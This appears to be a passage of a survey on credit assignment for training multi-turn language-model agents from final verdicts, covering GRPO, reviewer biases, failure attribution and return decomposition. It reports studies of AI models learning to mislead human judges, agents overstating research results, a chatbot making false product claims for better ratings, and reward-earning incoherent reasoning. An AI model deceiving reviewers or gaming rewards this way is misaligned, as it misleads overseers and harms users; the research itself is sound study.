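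Most users of Cursor's agent currently respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between messages, so that users will judge complete results instead of single edits. The coding agent in the opening example already runs for 60 turns before anyone replies, so attributing the complaint to everything since the user's last message would blame all 60 turns equally.

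## What a single verdict on the final result can teach

Blaming all 60 turns equally is a common way to train language-model agents. Two widely used algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, apply the final verdict to every turn. In any one attempt, most turns get undeserved praise or blame. These errors tend to cancel across many attempts, so equal credit can work if the agent makes enough attempts and someone judges them all.

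### One verdict, copied to every turn

In REINFORCE, every turn's credit is the final reward minus a baseline $b$, which is roughly the reward the agent usually gets:

$$c_t = R(\tau) - b \quad \text{for every turn } t$$

If reviewers approve 60% of the agent's work, $b$ is 0.6, so every turn gets +0.4 after an approval and −0.6 after a rejection. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this family of algorithms and showed that, on average, their updates point in the direction that raises expected reward, including in some tasks with delayed reward.

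GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token the agent wrote in attempt $i$ gets the credit $A_i$. Suppose the coding agent attempts the database task eight times and a reviewer approves five results. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so every turn of an approved attempt gets +0.77 and every turn of a rejected one gets −1.29.

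An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value $V$ at each point, so different tokens can receive different credit. GRPO does not use a critic, which is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). However, GRPO often needs far more attempts per task, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

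In the 60-turn example, the wrong edit at turn 12 gets −1.29, and so do the other 59 turns, even if all of them were sound.

Approving a successful result can also reward bad actions. Suppose another attempt edits the right file, but also rereads the same files for ten turns and deletes a useful test. If the reviewer doesn't notice and approves the result, the rereading and the deletion each get +0.77. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues similarly found that models could earn high rewards while writing incoherent or invented reasoning.

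The length of an attempt also affects how much credit each token gets. *RAGEN* uses a version of GRPO that averages over the tokens of each attempt, so when a failure runs twice as long, each token gets half as much blame. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent version for search agents, which avoids this by giving every token in the group equal weight.

### Why equal credit is right on average

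In a simplified task with new numbers, the agent chooses between two options at each of 60 turns, picking each with probability 0.5. Only the choice at turn 12, which file to edit, affects the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer approves 80% of attempts that edit the right file and 40% of those that edit the wrong one, so 60% overall.

With a baseline of 0.6, editing the right file gets an average credit of $0.8 - 0.6 = +0.2$, and editing the wrong one gets $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$. At any other turn, both options lead to approval 60% of the time, so both get an average credit of zero. These averages equal the advantages, even though REINFORCE never estimated the value of any turn.

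The test run at turn 20 therefore becomes less likely after rejections and more likely again after approvals. GRPO's credits add up to zero within a group, so if all eight attempts run the tests, the positive and negative credits for running them cancel.

GRPO differs from plain REINFORCE in two small ways. The group average includes the attempt's own result, which shrinks the average credit by an eighth in a group of eight but doesn't change its direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each task counts. If only one of eight attempts is approved, it gets +2.65, but if five are approved, each gets +0.77. Neither change gives one turn more credit than another within the same attempt.

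An agent can learn from a final verdict only about choices that vary between attempts and affect what the reviewer sees. If every attempt wastes ten turns rereading files, the credit for rereading cancels to zero, so training doesn't discourage it. If only some attempts waste those turns, a reviewer who sees just the finished code has no reason to prefer the others.

### How many attempts it takes

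With few attempts, the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose the agent makes $N$ attempts at the simplified task and, at each turn, takes each option in half of them. The update then changes each turn in proportion to its measured gap, which is the approval rate with one option minus the approval rate with the other. The true gap is 0.4 at turn 12 and zero everywhere else. At an irrelevant turn, the measured gap varies around zero with a standard deviation of

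$$\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.96}{N}}$$

With 8 attempts this is 0.35. Under a normal approximation, an irrelevant turn has about a 25% chance of showing a gap of at least 0.4 in either direction. So about 15 of the 59 irrelevant turns will appear to matter at least as much as turn 12 really does. Bringing that number below one takes about 35 attempts.

Those figures are too low because they compare chance gaps with the true gap at turn 12, and the measured gap there is also noisy. Accounting for that noise raises the 15 turns to about 19 and the 35 attempts to about 63.

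We can use this example to check a claim in Zhang's survey, that when a yes-or-no reward has to cover 100 turns, each action's signal is about 100 times weaker relative to the noise than it would be in a task with one turn. For a single decisive turn this isn't right. The noise in the gap at turn 12 depends on the number of attempts, and adding irrelevant turns doesn't change it. More turns create more chances for a false alarm, meaning an irrelevant turn with a measured gap of at least 0.4, but the number of attempts needed grows slowly:

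| Turns in the task | Attempts until fewer than one false alarm is expected | Attempts until the real effect outweighs the noise from all turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5 |
| 10 | 16 | 59 |
| 60 | 35 | 359 |
| 100 | 40 | 599 |

The survey's argument is about the variance of the whole update, which adds up over the turns. The last column compares the squared gap at turn 12 with the variance summed over all turns. Going from one turn to 100 multiplies the attempts needed by about 120, close to the survey's figure. The combined noise matters in practice because a random push on one turn also affects the others.

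The claim also holds for individual actions if all 100 turns matter equally. If 60% of verdicts are positive, 100 independent choices share a limited amount of variation, so each can change the approval rate by at most about 10 percentage points. A single decisive choice could change it by nearly 100. The number of attempts needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so a difference a tenth as large requires 100 times as many attempts. Equal credit is therefore much better at finding one serious mistake than at improving many slightly careless habits.

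Real attempts don't line up this neatly. Their histories diverge after a few turns, so turn 20 in one may be a completely different decision from turn 20 in another. The network has to recognise that two situations are similar before evidence from one can help with the other. But it trains on many tasks, and a choice such as whether to run the tests comes up in most of them.

### What outcome-only training has achieved

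The best argument for equal credit is that it has produced strong reasoning models. According to Zhang's survey, DeepSeek-R1 learned long chains of reasoning through GRPO, with a reward only for a correct final answer. Its solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, average about 23,000 tokens. Each solution counts as one turn, but it contains thousands of choices that all share the same credit, and most of them made no difference to the answer.

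Zhang suggests that equal credit works reasonably well there because few of those choices are critical, which fits the calculation above. DeepSeek-V3's developers also used GRPO on writing and role-playing, which don't have one correct answer.

Equal credit also has practical advantages. Nobody has to define steps, label them, or train a model to score them, so the agent can't learn to produce steps that merely look good to such a model. However, the reasoning results came from tasks where a computer could easily check huge numbers of answers. They show that the noise can average out with enough verdicts, but they don't show that a few hundred human verdicts would be enough.

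### A theorem about totals and steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from final scores needn't be much harder than learning from a score for every step. Their result concerns a fixed collection of trajectories, each with only a total score $R$. The method first fits a model $\hat{r}$ that gives every step its own score, chosen so that the scores in each trajectory add up to the total:

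$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_r \sum_{(\tau, R)} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \right)^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps. This resembles TAMER's blended error, but the window is the entire trajectory. An ordinary learning algorithm can then use the fitted scores as if someone had judged every step.

For any policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average score and $J_{\hat{r}}(\pi)$ the average that the fitted model predicts. The theorem states that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and up to a constant factor,

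$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi) \, \log(|\mathcal{R}| / \delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judged trajectories and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate scoring models, one of which must be correct. The total score must lie between 0 and 1.

The coverage condition $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded agent did. In the simplified task, the recorded agent takes each option half the time. If the situation at each turn doesn't depend on earlier choices, a new policy that always takes one particular option takes it twice as often as the recorded agent at every turn, so $C = 2$.

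This is much better than the guarantee from a more obvious analysis, which would compare whole trajectories. The recorded agent has only a 1 in $2^{60}$ chance of making all 60 of the new policy's choices in a row, so the probability ratio in that analysis would be about $10^{18}$, making the guarantee useless.

Any such proof must account for errors that can cancel within a trajectory. The model might score an early step too high and a later one too low, and still match every total. The proof handles this by using situations that many recorded trajectories pass through. If different beginnings lead to the same situation and different endings follow it, an error in one beginning would have to cancel against the errors in all of those endings. This is possible only if the errors are nearly the same for every beginning, so the fitted totals remain accurate when a new policy combines beginnings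 and endings differently.

Keeping the error bound constant as trajectories get longer still requires $n$ to grow with $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many judged trajectories, and going from 10 steps to 60 takes 216 times as many. These are upper limits, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could lower them.

A bigger problem for language-model agents is that the agent's choice can depend on its entire history $h_t$, so a situation may have to include all of it. Two attempts that differ at turn 1 never have the same history again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a model adds each token to its context, the last situation contains the whole trajectory, so coverage of situations becomes coverage of trajectories. In the simplified task, $C$ goes back up to $2^{60}$. The favourable version of the theorem applies only if something shorter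 than the history, such as the current contents of the files, captures everything that matters for the verdict.

A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that gather new attempts as they learn. It finds that under a related coverage condition, learning from final scores takes only about $H$ times as many attempts as learning from step scores. But final scores can require far more attempts even when trajectories are short. In some two-step problems where the reward depends on $d$ features, the number of attempts needed grows with $d^2$ when each step is scored, but exponentially in $d$ when only the total is given.

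### When people give the verdicts

Both the averaging argument and the theorem depend on many verdicts, which are expensive to collect from people. In a typical academic experiment, described in the next part of this section, each update used 128 attempts and training ran for up to 400 updates, for a total of up to 51,200 verdicts. If a person needed 20 minutes to review each attempt, judging them all would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. At 73 seconds each, the average time people took to judge model-written responses to Reddit discussions, it would still take over 1,000 hours.

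GRPO also needs several verdicts on the same task, but a reviewer in an ordinary job usually sees only one finished version. In a group of one, the result equals the average, so the credit is zero. Using the average approval rate over all tasks as the baseline would avoid this, but every turn of an easy job would then get positive credit because the job was easy.

The usual solution is to collect fewer human verdicts and train a reward model to predict the rest. This makes coverage harder to maintain, because people judged earlier versions of the agent. Suppose an action appears in 1 of every 1,000 judged attempts and the improved agent takes it every time. Then $C$ is at least 1,000, and the error bound is about 32 times as large as with perfect coverage. Chen and colleagues also showed that an agent that first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore can get stuck and never collect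 the data that would correct the model. In their algorithm, the agent revises the reward model and its value estimates together as new verdicts arrive, so the verdicts can't all be collected at the start.

People often find it easier to compare two results than to score one. Jia and colleagues extended their theorem to such comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula, but the bound grows by a factor of at least $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the highest possible total score. This factor is about 7 for $V = 1$ and 22,000 for $V = 5$. When one result is far better than the other, almost everyone prefers it, so it is hard to tell from their answers how much better it is.

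Human verdicts can also be wrong. If reviewers reversed one verdict in ten at random in the simplified task, the number of attempts would rise from 35 to about 55. Real errors are often less random.

### When multi-turn training collapses

*RAGEN* gives evidence that training on final results can go wrong over several turns. Wang and colleagues used PPO and GRPO to train small language models on Bandit, a choice between two options with different payoffs, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In both, the models improved at first and then collapsed. Early in the Bandit training, the models reasoned in varied ways about what the options might mean, but later they repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues called this the echo trap.

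When a model was trained with PPO on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, its average reward collapsed at update 90. An earlier warning sign was a sharp drop in the spread of rewards between attempts at update 40.

The experiments don't establish that equal credit causes the echo trap, although Zhang's survey attributes it to equal credit because the signal is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. The repetitive responses came from Bandit, which has only one turn, so credit couldn't be spread across turns. PPO's critic gives different credit to different tokens, yet its models also collapsed, although later than GRPO's in Bandit and Sokoban. Neither algorithm collapsed in WebShop, a simulated online shop with several turns. Wang and colleagues think this was because the model was already fairly good at shopping.

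They also found that dropping tasks on which repeated attempts earned similar rewards partly remedied the problem, without changing how credit was divided. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most variable rewards delayed the collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less.

A year later, in *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) gave a more detailed explanation. They found that a model's reasoning can look varied while hardly depending on the task, a failure they call template collapse. To detect it, they check whether the model assigns a piece of reasoning a higher probability given the task that produced it than given any of the other tasks. With 64 tasks, completely generic reasoning would match its own task only 1.6% of the time. A related score correlated positively with final performance (+0.39), while the usual measures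 of variety correlated slightly negatively with it.

Their explanation starts from the group formula. If all attempts at a task get nearly the same reward, each one is close to the average, so the verdict has little effect on training. Training also includes terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour and keep its output varied, and these apply equally strongly to every task. When the verdicts have little effect, these terms dominate, and the model's responses to different tasks gradually become more alike.

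To test this, they sorted tasks into four groups by how much their rewards varied, and trained a separate model on each group. Performance fell steadily from the most variable group to the least. This is much better evidence than a correlation, although tasks with little variation may also differ in difficulty.

They then tried training on the more variable tasks with several algorithms. The results for a 3-billion-parameter model show the highest success rate without and with this filtering:

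| Task | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% → 28.9% | 12.1% → 21.1% |
| Frozen Lake | 67.0% → 77.9% | 70.9% → 67.9% |
| Mathematics questions | 92.6% → 93.2% | 91.2% → 92.4% |
| Number puzzles (one turn) | 97.9% → 97.9% | 95.7% → 97.9% |

So part of the problem attributed to equal credit in the survey comes from training on tasks where the verdicts hardly differ. But filtering out those tasks doesn't make equal credit as good as finer credit. Yin and colleagues used the same final results but gave some turns more credit than others, and their agents beat the strongest alternatives by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points on a difficult search benchmark. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* also reports faster and more stable training on search tasks, but its agents received extra rewards at each turn, so they had more information to learn from.

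When Wang and colleagues made the ice in Frozen Lake more slippery, so that luck decided more of the outcomes, filtering lost its advantage at the highest levels of randomness. The rewards still varied, but the variation no longer reflected what the agent had done. An inconsistent reviewer could cause the same problem by approving some attempts and rejecting others that were equally good, which would make a task look informative when it wasn't.

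## Errors people make when they judge late or see only the result

Collecting more verdicts averages out reviewers' random mistakes, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most reviewers make in the same direction. Training on those mistakes pushes the agent the wrong way.

### Judging a decision by its luck

A good decision can turn out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in another.

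The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They knew the same odds as the physician, so they learned nothing new about the decision from its result. They still rated decisions that turned out well an average of 0.70 points higher. Each student saw every case with both a good and a bad result, and rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and lower in 9%. Many remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably made the effect look smaller.

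Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 online participants. Each person saw only one version, and the gap was larger:

| Average rating | Physician decides, success | Physician decides, death or failure | Patient decides, success | Patient decides, death or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, 20 students | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
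| 2023, 692 participants | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In both studies, a bad result lowered the physician's rating more than the patient's. An AI agent also decides on someone else's behalf, so the physician is probably the closer comparison.

Most people in the replication thought the result should count. Only 44 thought it shouldn't, but even they rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure. The group is small, but its ratings suggest that telling reviewers to ignore the result won't be enough. Baron and Hershey suggest that people overuse a sensible rule. If we don't know what a decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. A death on the operating table also draws attention to the arguments against operating.

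This bias may do little harm when a reviewer gives a single verdict on finished work. Training on final results already depends partly on luck, and over many attempts an action that fails 8% of the time gets blamed about 8% of the time. The bias does more harm when there are few attempts. Suppose the coding agent deletes an old database table without making a backup, which is harmless 92% of the time. There is a 51% chance that eight attempts in a row all end well. If they do, a reviewer who judged the decision itself would still object every time, but one who went by the result would approve all eight, and the agent would learn to skip the backup.

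Knowing the result also changes what people think was predictable. Baron and Hershey describe 1975 experiments in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how a situation had ended, then asked them what others who didn't know the ending would have predicted. The people who knew the ending overestimated how likely it would have seemed to the others. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that the service couldn't reach its database may think the right configuration file was obvious at turn 12, and so blame the agent for a bad decision when it lacked information.

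One possible safeguard is to show reviewers the log only up to the decision and hide the result until they have rated the decision. The log records what the agent had seen, so reviewers have less need to infer this from the result. In 2016 research by Sezer and colleagues, cited by Aiyer and colleagues, people showed less outcome bias when researchers first drew their attention to the decision maker's intentions. Neither study involved AI agents.

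### Remembering the worst moment and the end

A person who watched the agent work may remember the session selectively. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, which involved more total pain but ended less painfully.

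Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. A simple version of this peak-end rule is:

$$\text{remembered rating} = \frac{\text{peak} + \text{end}}{2}$$

Suppose a user's annoyance with the coding agent peaks at 8 out of 10 when the service fails and is 6 when the agent submits its work. If the user remembers the average of the peak and the end, the remembered annoyance is 7. If the agent instead spends 20 more turns tidying up and the user's annoyance ends at 2, the remembered annoyance falls to 5, although the user has put up with more in total. Training on that rating would reward the tidying and any other way of ending pleasantly. Ten wasted turns in the middle would not lower the agent's rating unless they became the worst moment.

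No one seems to have tested this directly with people judging AI agents, and it may not carry over well. The people in the experiment were remembering their own pain, while a reviewer can reread a log. Someone who has worked beside an agent for three hours and has to give it one score is more like the people in the experiment.

### Finding the step that went wrong

To avoid blaming every turn, a reviewer can try to name the one that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how hard this is. They built a data set, Who&When, from 184 logs of teams of language-model agents failing at research and web tasks.

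They define a mistake at step $t$ as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

$$\Delta_t(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau \text{ failed and the corrected trajectory succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition is also more generous than the advantage, because it assumes the agent acts correctly after the fix, while the advantage assumes it behaves as it usually does. In the coding example, the agent could have saved the job by editing the right file at turn 12, or by going back to fix it at turn 42, after the service failed, instead of starting on a workaround. Turn 12 counts because it came first, although the agent might learn just as much from turn 42.

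Three experts in AI agents labelled the logs. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the websites it had used, to see whether the agent had missed information or the information wasn't there. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work.

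The study uses the resulting labels as its answer key, so it doesn't measure how accurate people are. The experts also judged what a correction would have changed by reading, without rerunning the system. They were instructed to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and to allow for some subjectivity. Experts who reached agreement this way could still all have made the same mistake.

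Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to find the decisive step without knowing the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Correct step, logs of up to 10 steps | Correct step, logs of 5 to 130 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Read the whole log at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Check one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 16.6% | 6.9% |

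On the short logs, every method did worse than guessing. Giving the one-step-at-a-time method the correct answer raised its accuracy to 25.5% on those logs but didn't help on the long ones. All the methods had close to zero accuracy on logs of more than 90 steps. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these accuracies are mainly of historical interest, but the effect of length has held up better. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which uses the same logs, also finds that the exact step is hardest to identify in the long ones, which average 52 turns.

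Length seems to make the task harder for people too. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently looked for the earliest mistake responsible for each failure, ignoring mistakes that the agent had later repaired. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.91 on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but 0.67 on the longer software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. On about 8% of the software logs, no two annotators chose the same step. The software logs also contain much more code, so length may not be the only reason for the lower agreement.

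Often, more than one step may contribute to a failure. The annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marked every such step and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. This is more realistic than looking for a single step, but their criteria include tool errors that the agent handled badly. In the coding example, annotators using these criteria could mark the failed connection at turn 41 as well as the wrong edit.

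The data set Who&When Pro avoids human hindsight. According to *ReCast* (2026), the data set's creators took successful attempts, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 cases in which the result changed to failure, so the cause is known from the start. But inserted errors may be easier to recognise than the mistakes agents make by themselves, or may differ from them in other ways.

These studies measure whether annotators agree, not which wrong steps they choose, so none of them shows that people tend to blame the symptom. If people do, the effect on credit would be serious. Suppose reviewers reject 40% of attempts, every attempt includes starting the service to check it, and half of the rejections blame that check with a credit of −1. The check's average credit is then −0.2, so the agent learns to check less. Giving every turn the same credit would be safer, because the blame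 and praise for the check would cancel out.

Scattered errors do much less harm. Zhang and colleagues found that all three methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault in one team, although they were often wrong about individual logs. A reviewer who names the faulty turn in a 60-turn trajectory only 20% of the time, and otherwise picks another turn at random, still blames the faulty turn about 15 times as often as any other.

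### Approving the report instead of the work

Finding the faulty step only matters if the reviewer notices that something is wrong. A reviewer who reads the agent's account of its work, or tests the work briefly, may reward the agent because the work looks correct, whether or not it is.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model with a reward model, and they did this for questions about long passages of text. For programming, they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

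They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Training made the models more convincing while barely making them more correct:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
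|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could still pass every test a student wrote, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one.

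In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the training setup. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading questions never saw the passage. The model being trained saw a passage cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the reward models' information was intentional, but the original paper hadn't mentioned it.

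Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as reward increased. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. So the original numbers are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training, although the judges did approve more wrong outputs.

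The flaw illustrates the danger, because a reward model that can't see the passage can only reward an answer for sounding right. A reviewer who reads only an agent's final summary has much the same problem. Suppose that in the simplified task from the previous section, a persuasive summary raises approval of attempts that edited the wrong file from 40% to 70%. The gap at turn 12 then shrinks from 40 points to 10, and detecting it takes about 16 times as many attempts. The turn where the agent wrote the summary also gets positive credit because the summary hid the mistake.

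Recent agents overstate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new training method. Despite thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved only 15% of the improvement from a recent human invention, and the agents' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Epoch AI wasn't misled because it could measure the methods directly, but a busy reviewer with only the write-up would have been easier to mislead.

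Seeing the underlying work helps reviewers, at least in research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared an automated reviewer of AI-written papers with peer review that also examined the materials behind the papers. It concluded that the automated reviewer couldn't be trusted by itself. The fuller review exposed three kinds of failure.

### Judging before the consequences

Even a careful reviewer who sees all the work may have to predict how it will turn out, and agents can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping chatbot that helps customers choose between three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them.

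Let $U(s)$ be the value of a purchase when the facts about the product are $s$. A rating at the end of the conversation and a rating after the purchase depend on different expectations:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation, and $P$ is a simulation of what happens after the purchase. Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the chatbot's false claim raises the customer's confidence that the television is suitable from 30% to 90%, $V_{\text{now}}$ rises from −0.4 to 0.8. The television hasn't changed, so $V_{\text{later}}$ stays the same. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to lie, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

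Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. They trained another on ratings given after a simulated purchase revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement. A language model gave all the training ratings. Two hundred people then tried the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the simulated purchase |
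|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The value of a person's decision was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the result, so immediate ratings could not have shown which was better. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's immediate ratings were not significantly correlated with the value of their decisions.

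This is strong evidence that the timing of the feedback mattered, because the training ratings differed mainly in what the judge knew, and people tested the result. It is weaker evidence about human feedback, since no person supplied those ratings. The conversations were also short, with pre-written replies, and the important consequence was a simple fact about the product.

### What waiting costs

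People may judge an action better after seeing its consequences, which gives them a reason to wait. Bowling trainers waited briefly, watching the pins fall before they pressed a key. But the longer people wait, the more actions their verdict might concern.

A rough calculation shows how these effects compare. Suppose training gives equal credit to all $n$ turns that might be responsible, and the verdict is correct with probability $q$. If wrong verdicts are random, they shrink the measured effect of a decisive turn by a factor of $2q - 1$. The number of attempts needed for that effect to outweigh the combined noise from all the turns is then roughly proportional to

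$$\frac{n}{(2q - 1)^2}$$

Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time just after a 60-turn job and 95% of the time a few weeks later, when any hidden faults have appeared. Waiting reduces the number of attempts training needs as long as $n$, the number of turns the verdict could concern, stays below $(0.9 / 0.5)^2 = 3.24$ times its original value, or about 194 turns. So waiting helps if the agent has done no more than two further jobs of the same length on that service. If it has done 20, the late verdict could concern 1,260 turns, and training needs about 6.5 times as many attempts as with the early verdict.

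Good records can help a reviewer narrow down the cause of a failure. If nobody has touched the service since the agent submitted its work, the reviewer still has only the agent's 60 turns to consider, even weeks later. But if colleagues have edited the code or someone has updated the database, the cause may not be one of the agent's actions. A late verdict then depends more on luck, and people who judge by results will blame the agent for some of the bad luck.

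The calculation also assumes that early mistakes are random. If a chatbot persuades nearly every customer that the television has 8K resolution, a thousand immediate ratings will be wrong in the same way. Waiting can then be worthwhile, even if it makes credit much harder to assign, because training on more early ratings would only reinforce the same error.

Simulating consequences avoids part of this conflict because it shows the judge what might happen later while leaving only one conversation's actions to judge. Before judging the coding agent's work, a reviewer could restart the service and send it a day's worth of realistic requests. This would catch a bad database address, but perhaps not a workaround that fails after three weeks. Liang and colleagues recognise this limit and expect tasks with many stages to need simulations that adapt as the situation develops.

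## Dividing a final verdict among the steps

Even when a trajectory receives only a final verdict, a training procedure can try to identify which turns were responsible for it. Every method needs information besides the verdict, such as other attempts at the same task or a known correct answer.

The coding agent from the opening example makes the methods easier to compare. Before turn 12, its chance of approval was 38%. Editing the right file would have raised that to 80%, but the agent edited the wrong one, which lowered it to 10%. This version of the example adds two invented details. First, every attempt starts the service at some point, so a failed connection is certain once the agent has edited the wrong file. Second, at turn 42, after seeing the failure, the agent begins its workaround instead of rechecking the configuration, which lowers the chance of approval from 10% to 2%.

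An ideal method would give turn 12 a credit of −0.28 and turn 42 a credit of −0.08. The test run at turn 20 and the check at turn 41 would get zero. GRPO gives all four turns the same negative credit.

### Predicting the verdict along the way

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a second network on finished attempts to predict the total reward, which researchers call the return. The network makes a new prediction $\hat{g}$ after each action, and the action's credit is the change:

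$$c_t = \hat{g}(h_t, a_t) - \hat{g}(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Return decomposition credits each step with the change in the predicted final verdict from before the step to after it. The intermediate predictions cancel when the credits are added up, so an agent can't increase its total credit by adding pointless turns.

The result depends on how much the network knows. One version below has learned from earlier attempts which file the service reads, and the other hasn't:

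| Turn | Action | Credit if the network knows the file | Credit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Edits the wrong file | −0.28 | 0 |
| 20 | Runs the tests | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | Starts the service | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | Begins the workaround | −0.08 | −0.36 |

The first network's prediction already reflects the problem before the connection fails. The second network's prediction changes only after the error message, when the agent is already at turn 42, so that turn gets the blame. If the network made each prediction with the action's result included in its input, the check at turn 41 would get the blame instead. This method therefore blames the turn at which the network's prediction first reflects the problem, which can be the cause or a symptom.

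Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that a poor division doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the credits in each attempt add up to the original return. This guarantee covers an agent that adds up all the credit following an action. A poor division can still mislead an agent that uses each turn's credit alone, although that method makes learning fast when the division is good.

They also described what they call the explaining-away problem, which may keep the network from ever learning about turn 12. The last state often contains everything needed to predict the return, so a network can predict accurately at the end without using the action that caused the result. A later reimplementation in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses the changes between states as input instead of the states themselves, so the network has to store an early change to use it later.

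RUDDER improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those where rewards came late. Zhang describes a similar method for language-model agents, SPA-RL. A small network rates progress between 0 and 1 after each turn, and the turn's credit is the increase in that rating.

### Restarting from the middle

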